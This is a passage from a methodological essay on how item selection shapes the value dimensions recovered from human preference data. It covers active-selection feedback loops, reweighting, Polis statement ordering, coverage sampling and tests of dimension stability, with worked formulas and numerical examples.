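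The existing evidence partly supports each explanation. On Community Notes, the left–right positions that Andreou and Sirivianos learned from other topics helped predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine, so politics connects opinions across separate public controversies. But those two topics are also politically contested, so the result doesn't show whether politics connects opinions on everyday items. In Community Alignment, annotators' politics were related to how much they liked technology-based solutions and even mentions of food. This suggests that politics has some influence on preferences outside political subjects, though the low $\tau$ for food means that its influence there must be small.

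A more direct test would measure people's politics with a separate questionnaire, because an axis computed from their choices could change meaning with the mix of items. It would then give the same people both political and everyday prompts. The responses offered for the everyday prompts would need to differ in ways that might appeal more to one side than the other, such as deference to experts or respect for tradition. Otherwise, finding no political influence could mean only that the items couldn't detect it.

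## Feedback loops when items are chosen for disagreement

Volunteers on Community Notes choose what to rate, and political posts get a disproportionate share of the ratings. A selection rule can concentrate people's judgements in the same way. In active selection, a model fitted to the labels collected so far determines which items people label next. The usual aim is to save money. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) looks for the pairs of responses that a reward model can learn the most from, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

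Active selection can change the value dimensions if a researcher uses the new labels to compute them, but not if the researcher only uses the labels to place a new person on existing dimensions.

### Placing a new person on fixed axes

Shenfeld and colleagues use active selection only to place people. Once they have learned the basis rewards, they hold them fixed and choose each new user's questions in the light of that user's earlier answers. The next question is the one whose answer they can predict least reliably, given what they still don't know about the user's weights. In their approximation, this means choosing the pair of responses that maximizes

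$$\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi, \qquad H = \sum_s P_s(1-P_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top + \beta I$$

Here $\phi$ is the difference in basis rewards between the two responses, the sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, $P_s$ is the predicted choice probability on question $s$, and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large.

Suppose the basis has two rewards, formality and brevity, and a user has answered eight questions about formality, each with near-even odds of either answer. Each question adds 0.25 to the formality entry of $H$. With $\beta = 1$, that entry is 3 and the brevity entry is 1, so another formality question scores 1/3 and a brevity question scores 1. The rule therefore picks the direction the user has answered least about. Shenfeld and colleagues then generate two responses that differ in that direction. They report that 10 to 20 questions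 are enough.

These answers change only the user's weights, so no order of questions can rotate the axes. But the axes can change if a developer later adds the same answers to the training data and refits the basis. This could easily happen by accident. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) cites earlier work for the point that datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them.

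### How the loop works

Suppose people differ on two unrelated values, A and B, with a variance of 1 on each. Every item loads 0.5 on one value and zero on the other, and 250 people answer every item the researcher selects. Of the first 20 items, 19 happen to be about A and one about B.

The signal is 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With 20 items and 250 people, the detection threshold is about √(20/250) = 0.28, so the analysis detects A but not B.

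The researcher next uses the fitted basis $V$ to predict how much people will disagree about each remaining item. In the reward model, the predicted variance of the reward gap between people is

$$\Delta^\top V \Sigma V^\top \Delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of people's weights. At this point $V$ has one column, which points along A. If a pair of responses differs only in B, and B is at right angles to A in the embedding space, then $V^\top\Delta = 0$. The predicted disagreement is zero, however sharply people would split if someone asked them.

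The next five batches of 20 items are therefore all about A, which brings the totals to 119 items about A and one about B. A's share of the signal has risen from 95 to 99 per cent, and the threshold that B must pass has risen from 0.28 to 0.69. If the researcher had instead drawn those 100 items at random from a pool in which 40 per cent were about B, B would have about 41 items and a signal of about 10.

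The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The estimate of A becomes more precise with every batch, and accuracy on held-out choices is high because nearly all of those choices are also about A. The prediction that people agree about B is wrong, but items about B are not chosen because of it, so no one collects the labels that would refute it.

The loop can occur without an unlucky start. Even if the predictions are perfect and people differ only slightly more on A than on B, with variances of 1 and 0.9, a rule that always takes the most divisive item will take every item about A before any about B. The imbalance begins to shrink only when the pool runs out of items about A, which may never happen if a language model can keep writing new ones.

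Other selection rules can work against the loop. *ActiveDPO* (2025) scores items by how uncertain the current reward estimates are and gives lower scores to items similar to ones people have already labelled. Under such a rule, items about B would score higher because they are unfamiliar, if the features used to measure similarity capture B. But if a researcher applied the formula from Shenfeld and colleagues with basis rewards that captured only A, a pair about B would have $\phi = 0$ and would score zero, as it would under the disagreement rule.

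The cycle of selecting, labelling and refitting is common in current work on preference data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes prompts in batches, estimates a range for each response's reward, collects preferences and retrains the reward model on everything collected so far. Because the pipeline works through a given list of prompts, any feedback loop would change which responses people compare, not which topics they see.

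### Disagreement that comes from ambiguity

Selecting for disagreement also favours items that people interpret differently. "The government should protect families" might mean paying child benefit or making divorce harder, so two people with identical views on both policies could give opposite answers.

Vote totals can't separate ambiguity from a difference in values. Suppose two items each split people 50 to 50. On the first item, half of the people choose response A with 95 per cent probability and the other half choose it with 5 per cent probability. The second item is worded so unclearly that everyone picks at random. Both items have the maximum entropy of one bit, so a rule based on totals ranks them equally. But knowing who is answering removes 0.71 bits of the uncertainty about the first item and none about the second.

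Asking everyone twice would show the difference, since about 90 per cent of people would repeat their answer to the first item and only 50 per cent to the second. This test fails if each person reads the item the same way every time. The researcher can then reword the item once for each reading and check whether people still disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies more generally when choices between pairs can identify the meaning of a disagreement.

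Ambiguous items cause a different problem from the loop. They add noise and use up labels, but if the noise is unrelated from one item to the next, it doesn't favour A over B. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, when they simulated active selection on tweets that people had labelled for moral content. A rule that chose the tweets with the most uncertain predictions kept selecting the same tweets for more labels. The annotators' disagreements about these tweets were irreconcilable, so more labels could not reduce the uncertainty, and predictions for individual annotators at first got worse.

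### Correcting the mix with weights

A researcher can partly undo the loop by choosing some items at random. Suppose 60 per cent of the pool is about A and 40 per cent about B. The researcher uses 90 per cent of the labels on items about A, chosen for their predicted disagreement, and the other 10 per cent on items drawn uniformly at random from the whole pool. A then receives 90 + 6 = 96 per cent of the labels and B receives 4 per cent.

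Dividing each value's share of the pool by its share of the labels gives the weights that restore the original mix:

$$w_A = \frac{0.60}{0.96} = 0.625, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.40}{0.04} = 10$$

Suppose each of 1,000 labels concerns a different item. After weighting, the 960 items about A count as 600 and the 40 about B count as 400. If every item has a loading of 0.5, the weighted signals are 150 and 100, the same as for 1,000 items drawn uniformly.

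The weights restore the balance but not the lost precision, because each of the 40 labels about B, with all its noise, now counts ten times. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{960 \times 0.625^2 + 40 \times 10^2} \approx 229$$

The 100 random labels alone would count as 100, so the 900 selected ones add the equivalent of only about 129 random labels. This assumes that labels about A and B vary equally and that the researcher wants to describe the whole pool. The selected labels are still useful to someone interested only in A.

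A larger random share quickly improves matters:

| Share drawn at random | Labels about B, out of 1,000 | Weight of each | Equivalent number of uniform labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 229 |
| 30% | 120 | 3.3 | 574 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 800 |

In their general method, Farquhar and colleagues weight each selected item by roughly $1/(Nq)$, where $N$ is the number of items in the pool and $q$ is the item's chance of being selected next. They adjust this weight because the pool shrinks as people label it. They prove that the weighted average of a fixed model's prediction errors is then unbiased, provided that every unlabelled item always has some chance of selection. A researcher can make any selection rule meet this condition by occasionally ignoring the rule and picking an unlabelled item uniformly at random.

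Without random draws, no weighting can correct the result. Items about B have $q = 0$, so the formula divides by zero, and they have no labels to weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then leaves out the ignored items' contribution. Suppose the average prediction error is 0.2 on items about A and 0.7 on items about B. The true average over the pool is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, but the estimate includes only the first term, 0.12, and nothing in the labels shows that 0.28 is missing.

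Weighting doesn't always improve a model, even when it removes the bias. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, it helped linear regression, but neural networks that classify images performed about the same or slightly worse with it. Active selection favours hard examples, which makes the average error look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. In the neural networks, these two effects partly cancelled out. A basis of a few linear dimensions is probably more like the regression, because each label affects axes that apply to every item. The effect of weighting is harder to predict when a neural network computes the basis rewards, as in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues.

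Weights can also restore only the mix of the pool. If the pool contains too little about B, a uniform or stratified draw from it will too.

### What studies have measured

No study appears to have measured how active selection changes the value dimensions that researchers recover. The feedback loop follows from the model's mathematics, but its strength in real preference data is unknown.

Existing studies mostly test whether active selection reduces the number of labels needed. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reviews active selection methods for preference data and describes their purpose as estimating a preference model or improving the language model trained on it. Some of these methods already include a safeguard, such as requiring prompts to be diverse as well as selecting for uncertainty. The paper itself studies how to divide a labelling budget between different kinds of people.

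Choosing items for disagreement may not even reduce the number of labels needed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that random choice was hard to beat with a rule that selects first by the language model's uncertainty and then by the gap between rewards, when both used the same number of labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports gains on many simulated control tasks when a program supplied the labels. But in a test with labels from real crowdworkers, none of the active methods beat its random version. If random selection does about as well, a researcher who wants to find value dimensions loses little by using it.

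Van der Meer and colleagues come closest to addressing the question because they set out to preserve disagreement. Their method chooses who labels an item as well as which item to label. One rule picks the annotator who has most often given the rarest label so far, another picks the annotator whose earlier items least resemble the new one, and a third picks the annotator who differs most from the others. They tested these rules by hiding existing labels and revealing them one at a time.

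The method worked best on a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people judged for safety, with about 73 judgements per conversation. The best combination of rules needed 38 per cent fewer labels than training on the full dataset. But choosing both the conversations and the annotators at random needed 37 per cent fewer, so nearly all of the saving came from collecting judgements one at a time instead of everyone's at once. The targeted rules improved some measures of accuracy, though. On two datasets with only three or four labels per item, choosing the annotators made little difference.

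Choosing annotators for their differences also distorted the amount of disagreement in the data. Late in the process, labels collected under the third rule matched the true level of disagreement on only 17 per cent of conversations, compared with 64 per cent when annotators were chosen at random. The rule mostly made conversations look more divisive than they were. The study didn't examine which dimensions the disagreement followed.

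### The order of statements in Polis

A similar loop could arise in Polis, an online system that governments and campaigners have used since the 2010s to consult large groups. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The system runs principal component analysis on the votes, places everyone on a two-axis map and divides them into groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). The number of axes is fixed in advance, like the single factor in Community Notes.

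Participants don't choose which statement comes next. The system draws it at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\text{priority} = \Big[\,a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\big(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes on the statement so far, and $a$ and $p$ are the shares of agreements and passes, adjusted so that both start at one half. The extremity $E$ is how far from the centre of the map the system would place someone who had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements with high loadings on the two axes. The last term favours new statements, since it starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

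The extremity term could create a feedback loop, because statements that load heavily on the current axes get more votes, and the next calculation of the axes uses those votes. A statement with an extremity of 1 has four times the priority of an otherwise identical one with an extremity of 0.

The treatment of missing votes could strengthen the effect. Polis, too, replaces missing votes with averages, which shrinks the covariances between statements that few people have seen. Suppose 60 per cent of participants have voted on each statement about A and 15 per cent on each statement about B, chosen at random for each statement. The covariances fall to 36 per cent of their true size for A and about 2 per cent for B. A's signal is then 16 times as large as B's, even if both have the same number of statements and the same level of disagreement. Statements about B therefore get lower loadings and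 lower priority.

Small and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. The system moves people who have cast few votes outwards on the map to compensate for their missing votes. Because statements with high loadings tend to come first, this correction may push people too far out early on.

Other parts of the formula counteract the loop. The bonus for new statements gives each one a chance to collect votes before its loading matters much. According to *Semi Randomly*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, any statement that moderators accept may appear to any participant at any time. Polis therefore meets the condition for correcting the mix with weights, at least in principle.

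The formula also rewards agreement, so it doesn't select purely for disagreement either. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepts has 121 times the priority of one with the same extremity that everyone rejects. The wording of a statement can therefore affect how many people see it. If seven of ten voters support licensing Uber drivers and the other three oppose it, "Drivers need a licence" has four times the priority of "Drivers don't need a licence", although both statements divide the voters in the same way.

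Passes have an even stronger effect. Three passes in the first three votes leave a statement with 1/256 of the priority it would have after three agreements. This helps filter out ambiguous statements, since the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording. It also mentions a debate about whether technical language leads people to pass on expert opinions. If so, the rule could suppress a real disagreement that only some participants understand.

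The order of statements matters less when participants vote on nearly all of them. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations. In some, participants could work through almost every statement, and the median participant voted on 93 per cent of those available. In open-ended conversations, where participants kept adding statements, the median participant voted on 15 per cent. The formula can have a large effect on the axes only in these open-ended conversations.

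A dominant axis can also appear in Polis without this formula. In a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on regulating Uber, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22 per cent of the variance, compared with 6 per cent for the second. Polis did not yet order statements by earlier votes, but moderators had removed about half of the statements, so they still partly determined the item mix.

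Gelauff points out a natural experiment that could help measure the formula's effect. Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and a software bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Nobody has yet compared the results from these periods with those from other periods. The comparison would be difficult because the topics and participants also differ, and the exported data don't include which statements each person saw. Gelauff recommends that platforms record the selection probabilities, which researchers would also need to calculate weights.

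A simulation would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could take a conversation in which nearly everyone voted on nearly everything, hide the votes, and reveal them in the order that the formula would have produced. They could then repeat this with a uniform order, stopping after the same number of votes. Comparing the two sets of axes would show how far the formula moves them when the people and their opinions stay the same.

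## Sampling items for coverage without fixing the axes first

Weights can restore the mix of a pool of items, but someone still has to decide what goes into the pool. A researcher can balance it with equal numbers of items on values such as tradition, risk and fairness, but only for values she has already named. If she writes fifty items for each Inglehart–Welzel value, she will probably find something like the Inglehart–Welzel axes, and she won't learn whether people also differ over privacy or the treatment of animals.

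The alternative is to define a universe of possible items by a rule that doesn't mention values, then sample from it. Coverage is how fully a set of items spans that universe, so it can't be assessed until the universe is defined. For example, a thousand recipe requests could cover cooking well without covering politics at all. Researchers have used three main kinds of universe: what people ask, everything a language has words for, and everything people say about an issue.

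### What people ask

The most direct way to cover real use is to draw prompts from a chatbot's logs or have annotators write their own. Zhang and colleagues included annotators' own prompts in Community Alignment for this reason, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn of each conversation.

When items come from ordinary use, the size of a dimension shows how much that disagreement matters across the requests people typically make. But ordinary use can be narrow. For example, the LMArena conversations that Vodrahalli and colleagues analysed leaned towards technical subjects. People also tend to ask only what they expect a chatbot to answer well, so their requests may miss things they care about.

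Several recent datasets start from a list compiled for another purpose. *TaP* (2025) spreads its prompts over 724 subjects from a Chinese catalogue of undergraduate degrees. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts and DeepSeek-V2 wrote 50,929, yet the two sets were distributed very similarly across the catalogue's 12 disciplines. An outside list can therefore keep a model's tendencies from determining the mix of topics. But a list of degree subjects is a poor guide to what people ask about their families or their faith. GPT-4 also made all the choices between responses.

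*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, uses about 1,000 synthetic prompts based on principles in the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Hitzig and colleagues chose principles that people might reasonably interpret differently, such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". The prompts cover disagreements about OpenAI's own rules, so they could easily miss values absent from the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts "shapes which trade-offs are visible".

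*PLURAL* (2026) samples people much more carefully than items. It takes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. A language model then turns each person's survey answers into prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. The survey's questions therefore determine which values can appear. Finding the Inglehart–Welzel axes in this dataset would not be independent evidence for them, because those axes came from the same tradition of surveys.

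### What a language has words for

Saucier's studies of personality relied on the idea that people develop words for the differences that matter to them. Psychologists have applied the same idea to values by picking out the words in a dictionary that name values and asking people how important each value is to them.

Aavik and Allik did the first such study in 2002. They found 560 Estonian words for values and reduced them to 78. People's ratings of these words yielded six factors: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. These factors matched the scales of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's established questionnaire only moderately well, but the ratings had the same two broad dimensions that Schwartz had described. The choice of items seems to have affected the finer divisions more than the broadest ones.

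A Dutch study started with several thousand words, kept the 641 that seemed most relevant, and found eight factors in the ratings of 634 people. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* compared these results with ratings of 496 German words by 456 people. The two lists had 168 items in common, and the comparison found five shared factors. This is reasonable evidence that some dimensions recur in both languages. But a comparison based on shared items can't reveal a dimension that depends on words that appear in only one list.

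Researchers who draw items from a dictionary must also choose which words to include. Most personality studies have used only adjectives. *A New Taxonomy of Dutch Personality Traits* (De Raad and Barelds, 2008) added nouns, verbs and whole expressions, for a total of 2,365 items. It found eight factors instead of the usual five, though the language and the raters also differed from those of the English studies.

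Schwartz built his questionnaire from a theory of which values should exist. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, he largely dismissed the problems that supporters of the dictionary method saw in starting from a theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied to Schwartz in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* and compared how well each approach covers the domain of values.

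Aesthetics shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute. Schwartz's questionnaire has very little on it. Researchers in 20 countries could add missing values before using the questionnaire, and none mentioned aesthetics. This is only weak evidence that the gap is unimportant, because people find it hard to think of what is missing from a list. The dictionary method doesn't depend on anyone's memory, yet an aesthetic factor seems to have emerged in only one such study.

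In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the dictionary with text written by language models. They argue that dictionaries miss values that take more than one word to express, don't show which words matter most, and adapt poorly to new contexts. Their method extracts values from the text and keeps only the more frequent of any two near-duplicates. They then score 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, and find five factors, including risk-taking and rule-following.

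These factors describe differences between models, not people, and some probably come from the instructions meant to steer the models towards particular values. The claim of full coverage is also doubtful. It rests partly on Sorensen and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers rarely suggested missing values.

### What people say about an issue

Q methodology makes the universe of possible items more manageable by limiting it to a single issue. Researchers first collect the "concourse", which is everything people say about the issue. From it they select a few dozen statements, called the Q-sample, and each participant sorts these on a grid from most to least agreement. Factor analysis then groups people who sorted the statements similarly.

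Jedlicska, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *How to design a Q-sample*, describe how they selected statements for a study of how doctors see their role when patients are dying. They began with 18 interviews with medical students and junior doctors. Two researchers separately mapped the ideas in each theme, merged their maps and added points from earlier research. The team picked 84 ideas from the 11 resulting maps and turned them into 62 statements, keeping the interviewees' wording where possible. Removing duplicates and reversed statements left 54, which five experts reviewed.

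Jedlicska and colleagues gave more statements to the themes that mattered more to their interviewees, whereas some Q researchers give every theme the same number. They consider a sample balanced when it represents the full range of views in proportion to their importance. This justifies the mix of items without requiring the researchers to know the dimensions beforehand, but the mix still depends heavily on their judgement. For example, they left out very specific matters such as the death of infants, so a disagreement confined to that subject could not appear.

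The concourse also depends on whom the researchers ask. *Client-Centered Breastfeeding-Promotion Strategies* drew 172 statements from interviews with three lactation advisers and two mothers, and from published and online material. It gives 40 to 80 statements as the accepted size for a Q-sample. *A Q Methodological Study on Algorithmic Intimacy*, which concerns students' relationships with chatbots, drafted 46 statements from the research literature before interviewing ten students. Starting with the interviews would have made earlier researchers' concerns less likely to determine what the statements covered.

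*Stakeholders' Perceptions of the Nature-Based Healing Industry in South Korea* cites a warning that compiling statements mechanically, without regard to their context, makes the resulting factors hard to interpret. Scraping thousands of statements from the internet carries this risk, although it would be quicker.

### Spreading items through prompt space

A universe of chatbot prompts may contain millions of items, too many to read, so researchers embed every prompt and use an algorithm to choose a spread-out subset. Most of the methods below come from work on choosing training data for language models, but they apply equally well to choosing items for people to judge.

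One method clusters prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and samples from each cluster. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a version that takes the same number of prompts from every cluster. *OnceSelect* (2026) instead sets quotas in proportion to each cluster's size. If a log has 900 prompts about cooking and 100 about faith, a sample of 20 would include 10 about faith under the first rule and 2 under the second.

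Farthest-point selection doesn't need clusters. It starts with a random prompt, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away. The aim, as *Diversify and Conquer* (2024) puts it in mathematical form, is to choose a set $C$ that makes the largest remaining gap as small as possible:

$$\min_C\; \max_i\; \min_{c \in C}\; d(x_i, c)$$

Here $d(x_i, c)$ is the distance between prompt $x_i$ and a chosen prompt $c$.

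Suppose a researcher wants to choose three of the five prompts below, starting with the egg prompt. Two invented embedding models each place the prompts on a plane, the first mostly by subject and the second mostly by kind of request.

| Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Why does bread rise? | (1, 0) | (0, 5) |
| How do I fix this spreadsheet? | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |
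| Write a joke about printers | (5, 0) | (7, 0) |
| How do I prepare my son for communion? | (0, 8) | (2, 0) |

In the first model, communion is farthest from the egg, at a distance of 8, so the algorithm adds it. Bread is then 1 from its nearest chosen prompt, the joke is 5 and the spreadsheet is 6, so the algorithm adds the spreadsheet next. The three chosen prompts cover cooking, religion and computing.

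In the second model, the joke is farthest from the egg, at 7. The remaining distances are then 1 for the spreadsheet, 2 for communion and 5 for bread, so the algorithm adds bread. This selection covers instructions, jokes and explanations, but it leaves out communion, the prompt most likely to divide religious from secular people. Both selections are as spread out as the algorithm could make them from that starting point.

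*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses farthest-point selection on generated scenarios, with embeddings from Google's Gemini. It also weights each scenario by a disagreement score, so the more divisive of two similar scenarios is more likely to be chosen. When the goal is to find value dimensions, this weighting could bring back some of the problems of selecting for disagreement.

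A determinantal point process makes the choice at random but favours varied sets. Given a matrix $S$ of similarities between prompts, the version that fixes the number of prompts in advance draws a set $T$ with a probability proportional to the determinant of the part of $S$ that belongs to $T$. If every prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself, the determinant for two prompts with similarity $s$ is

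$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

so two near-identical prompts are very unlikely to appear together. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) explains the determinant geometrically, as the volume that the chosen embeddings span.

Suppose the egg and bread prompts have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the communion prompt. The determinants are 0.19 for egg and bread and 0.99 for each of the other two pairs. A draw of two prompts therefore contains both egg and bread 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent under uniform sampling. The communion prompt appears in 91 per cent of draws, and the egg and bread prompts in 54 per cent each.

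*Determinantal consensus clustering* (Vicente and Murua, 2021) used simulations to compare determinantal and uniform sampling for choosing starting points for clustering. Uniform sampling often failed to cover every part of the data, and determinantal sampling did better.

A further advantage for measuring dimensions is that researchers can, at least in principle, calculate every prompt's chance of selection, but this advantage is easy to lose. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common shortcut that searches for the single most varied set instead of drawing one at random, so most items have no chance of selection. *OnceSelect* first keeps only the roughly 30 per cent of examples its selector is least confident about, so the rest have no chance either.

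All these methods spread out the prompts, but the responses to varied prompts can still always differ in the same way. Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices no better when they included the prompts in their embeddings than when they used the responses alone. Researchers could therefore generate responses for many prompts and apply the same algorithms to the differences between the response embeddings.

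### Whether coverage just hides the axes

One objection to these methods is that they still involve choosing axes, but leave the choice to the embedding model. In the example with five prompts, the second model treated a question about communion as a minor variation on a question about eggs. This had the same effect as deciding that religion was unimportant, though no one made that decision. I think this objection applies to any selection based purely on distance, and no embedding model is neutral enough to avoid it.

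Spreading items evenly also over-represents rare requests. In the cooking and faith example, moving from proportional to equal quotas raises the share of faith prompts from 10 to 50 per cent. A shift of that size reversed the order of tradition and risk tolerance in the earlier example. Farthest-point selection over-represents rare requests even more, because it picks the most unusual prompts, including garbled ones.

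But frequency of use isn't the only reasonable measure of importance. People may seldom ask a chatbot whether to stop a parent's medical treatment, yet care far more about the answer than about the wording of a recipe. Researchers can report the dimensions under several weightings, such as one that follows real use and one that counts every cluster equally. If a dimension comes first under both, its rank doesn't depend much on the choice between them. If it is prominent only under equal weights, it may reflect real disagreement, but in situations that seldom arise.

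Random sampling avoids the problem of distance, because a uniform draw from a stated universe needs no embedding model. It also lets researchers treat items as a sample, as they do participants, and estimate how much the results would vary with a different draw. Hitzig and colleagues, who score language models against people's stated criteria, redraw the conversations at random 1,000 times and report how much the scores vary. Their intervals apply only to prompts of the kind they generated, since those prompts were not a random sample of what people ask.

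Random sampling can miss rare subjects. If 0.5 per cent of requests concern a subject, a random sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. A good design therefore needs some deliberately chosen items as well as a random sample.

### A design for collecting items

Suppose a researcher can pay 500 people to judge 60 items each. She first writes down the full set of items she will sample from, for example 100,000 English requests from one month of a chatbot's logs, and any exclusions.

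She then draws 40 prompts uniformly at random as a core that everyone judges. Estimating the covariance between two items directly requires people who judged both, and every pair of core items would have 500 such people. In *CoVal*, each prompt had about 17 participants out of roughly 1,000, so if the assignment was random, an average pair of prompts shared only 0.3 participants. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* describes, has four judgements on each of 10,461 comparisons, from a pool of 227 annotators. If they split the work evenly and at random, an average pair of comparisons shared 0.07 annotators.

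With 40 items and 500 people, the detection threshold is about √(40/500) = 0.28. If people's weights have a variance of 1 and relevant items have loadings of 0.5, a value needs at least two relevant items to be detected. The chance of getting at least two is 92 per cent for a value that 10 per cent of requests touch on, but only 19 per cent for a value that 2 per cent touch on.

The other 20 judgements per person go to stratified extras, which are prompts drawn separately from each part of the universe. The researcher divides the requests into 20 clusters and draws 20 prompts at random from each, giving 400 extras with 25 judges each. Each person should judge five prompts from each of four clusters. If each person judged one prompt from every cluster, no one would judge two prompts about faith, and a disagreement about faith would look like noise. The researcher should assign the clusters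 at random, because people who choose their own topics may differ less on them.

Next, she generates the responses, preferably with several models and with instructions to vary them, and lists the measurable contrasts before paying anyone to choose. If all the responses about faith are secular, she should generate new responses instead of replacing the prompts, which would change the prompts' chances of selection in ways that are hard to reconstruct.

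She should also record each prompt's chance of selection. A prompt from a cluster of 1,000 requests has about a 2 per cent chance of being in the core or the extras, so it represents about 49 requests. A prompt from a cluster of 20,000 has a 0.14 per cent chance and represents about 714. Anyone can later use these figures to reweight the results to match real use. The embedding model that formed the clusters then affects how precisely the study measures each subject, but it can't exclude a subject.

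The design is poorly suited to someone who only wants to train a reward model, because two thirds of the judgements are on just 40 prompts. Recent datasets contain parts of it. Community Alignment has a shared set of prompts, but they weren't sampled at random from real use. CoVal let participants write their own criteria for a good answer, which could reveal values that the researchers hadn't considered. However, no other participant saw or rated these criteria, so the data can't show whether people disagree about them. A second round that turned the most common criteria into new items for everyone would make any disagreement measurable.

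## Testing dimensions on held-out topics and resampled items

Even a well-designed study can produce a value dimension that is an accident of its data. Researchers can check by changing one part of the data, computing the dimensions again and seeing whether the same one comes back. A dimension is stable to the extent that it does, but the meaning of this depends on what they changed:

| What changes | What stays the same | What instability suggests |
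|---|---|---|
| The random seed that starts the fit | People and items | An unfinished fit, or several equally good solutions |
| The people | Items | Too few people, or populations that differ |
| The items, drawn from the same mix | People and topics | Too few items on the dimension |
| The topics | People | A dimension tied to particular topics |

A dimension can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the left–right axis in Community Notes barely moved when Andreou and Sirivianos resampled the notes, but the notes on some topics varied along quite different directions.

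### Comparing two solutions

Comparing two bases column by column doesn't work, because very different columns can give identical predictions. If both bases lie in the same embedding space, a researcher can compare the spaces that their columns span. She first replaces each basis with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same space, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are then the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces:

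$$\cos\theta_k = \sigma_k(Q_1^\top Q_2)$$

The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each space. The next is between the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on.

Suppose one basis has a column for formality and a column for brevity, and another has a column for their sum and a column for warmth, where all three qualities are perpendicular. No column in one basis matches a column in the other, and the closest pair has a cosine of 0.71. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the bases share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. For two random eight-column bases in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the smallest principal angle would be about 0.09.

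The angle between two preference directions gives equal weight to every direction in the embedding space, although responses differ much more along some than others. Two preference directions can therefore be far apart and still rank the responses in most pairs the same way. For example, Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two groups and estimated each group's shared preference direction. The two directions were 68 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.37), but the scores they gave to held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. One group's direction predicted the other group's choices 67.0 per cent of the time, and the other group's own direction predicted them 67.2 per cent of the time.

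If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the embedding differences between responses, the correlation between the scores from directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ is

$$\frac{v_1^\top S v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^\top S v_1)(v_2^\top S v_2)}}$$

A cosine of 0.37 gives a correlation of 0.92 if the responses have about 20 times as much variance along the part the two directions share as along the parts they don't. The high correlation matters more for predicting choices, but the low cosine matters when naming a direction after its closest concepts, because the two groups' directions might get different names.

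Two questionnaires with different items may have no common embedding space. If the same people answered both, a researcher can still compare the dimensions by computing each person's position from each questionnaire and correlating the positions. With several dimensions, canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of dimensions from each questionnaire that correlate most strongly, much as principal angles are used to find the directions that agree best.

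Tests across topics need many choices per person, because a low correlation between people's positions on two topics may only mean that each position rests on too few answers. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices, or about 13 per topic if they covered five topics equally. The largest disagreement that Movva and colleagues measured, over prose versus lists, had a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. If every choice is near even odds and every pair differs by one unit on the feature, tastes estimated from 13 choices on each of two topics would correlate at only 0.36, even if each person's true taste were the same on both. For cultural or spiritual reflections, with a standard deviation of 0.21, the correlation would be 0.13.

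### Splitting, omitting and resampling items

The simplest test of the items is to split them randomly into two halves, compute the dimensions separately in each half from the same people's answers, and correlate people's positions across the two halves. A researcher repeats this perhaps a hundred times, because any single split may be unusual. To see how much agreement arises by chance, she shuffles the answers to each item among the people and repeats the procedure.

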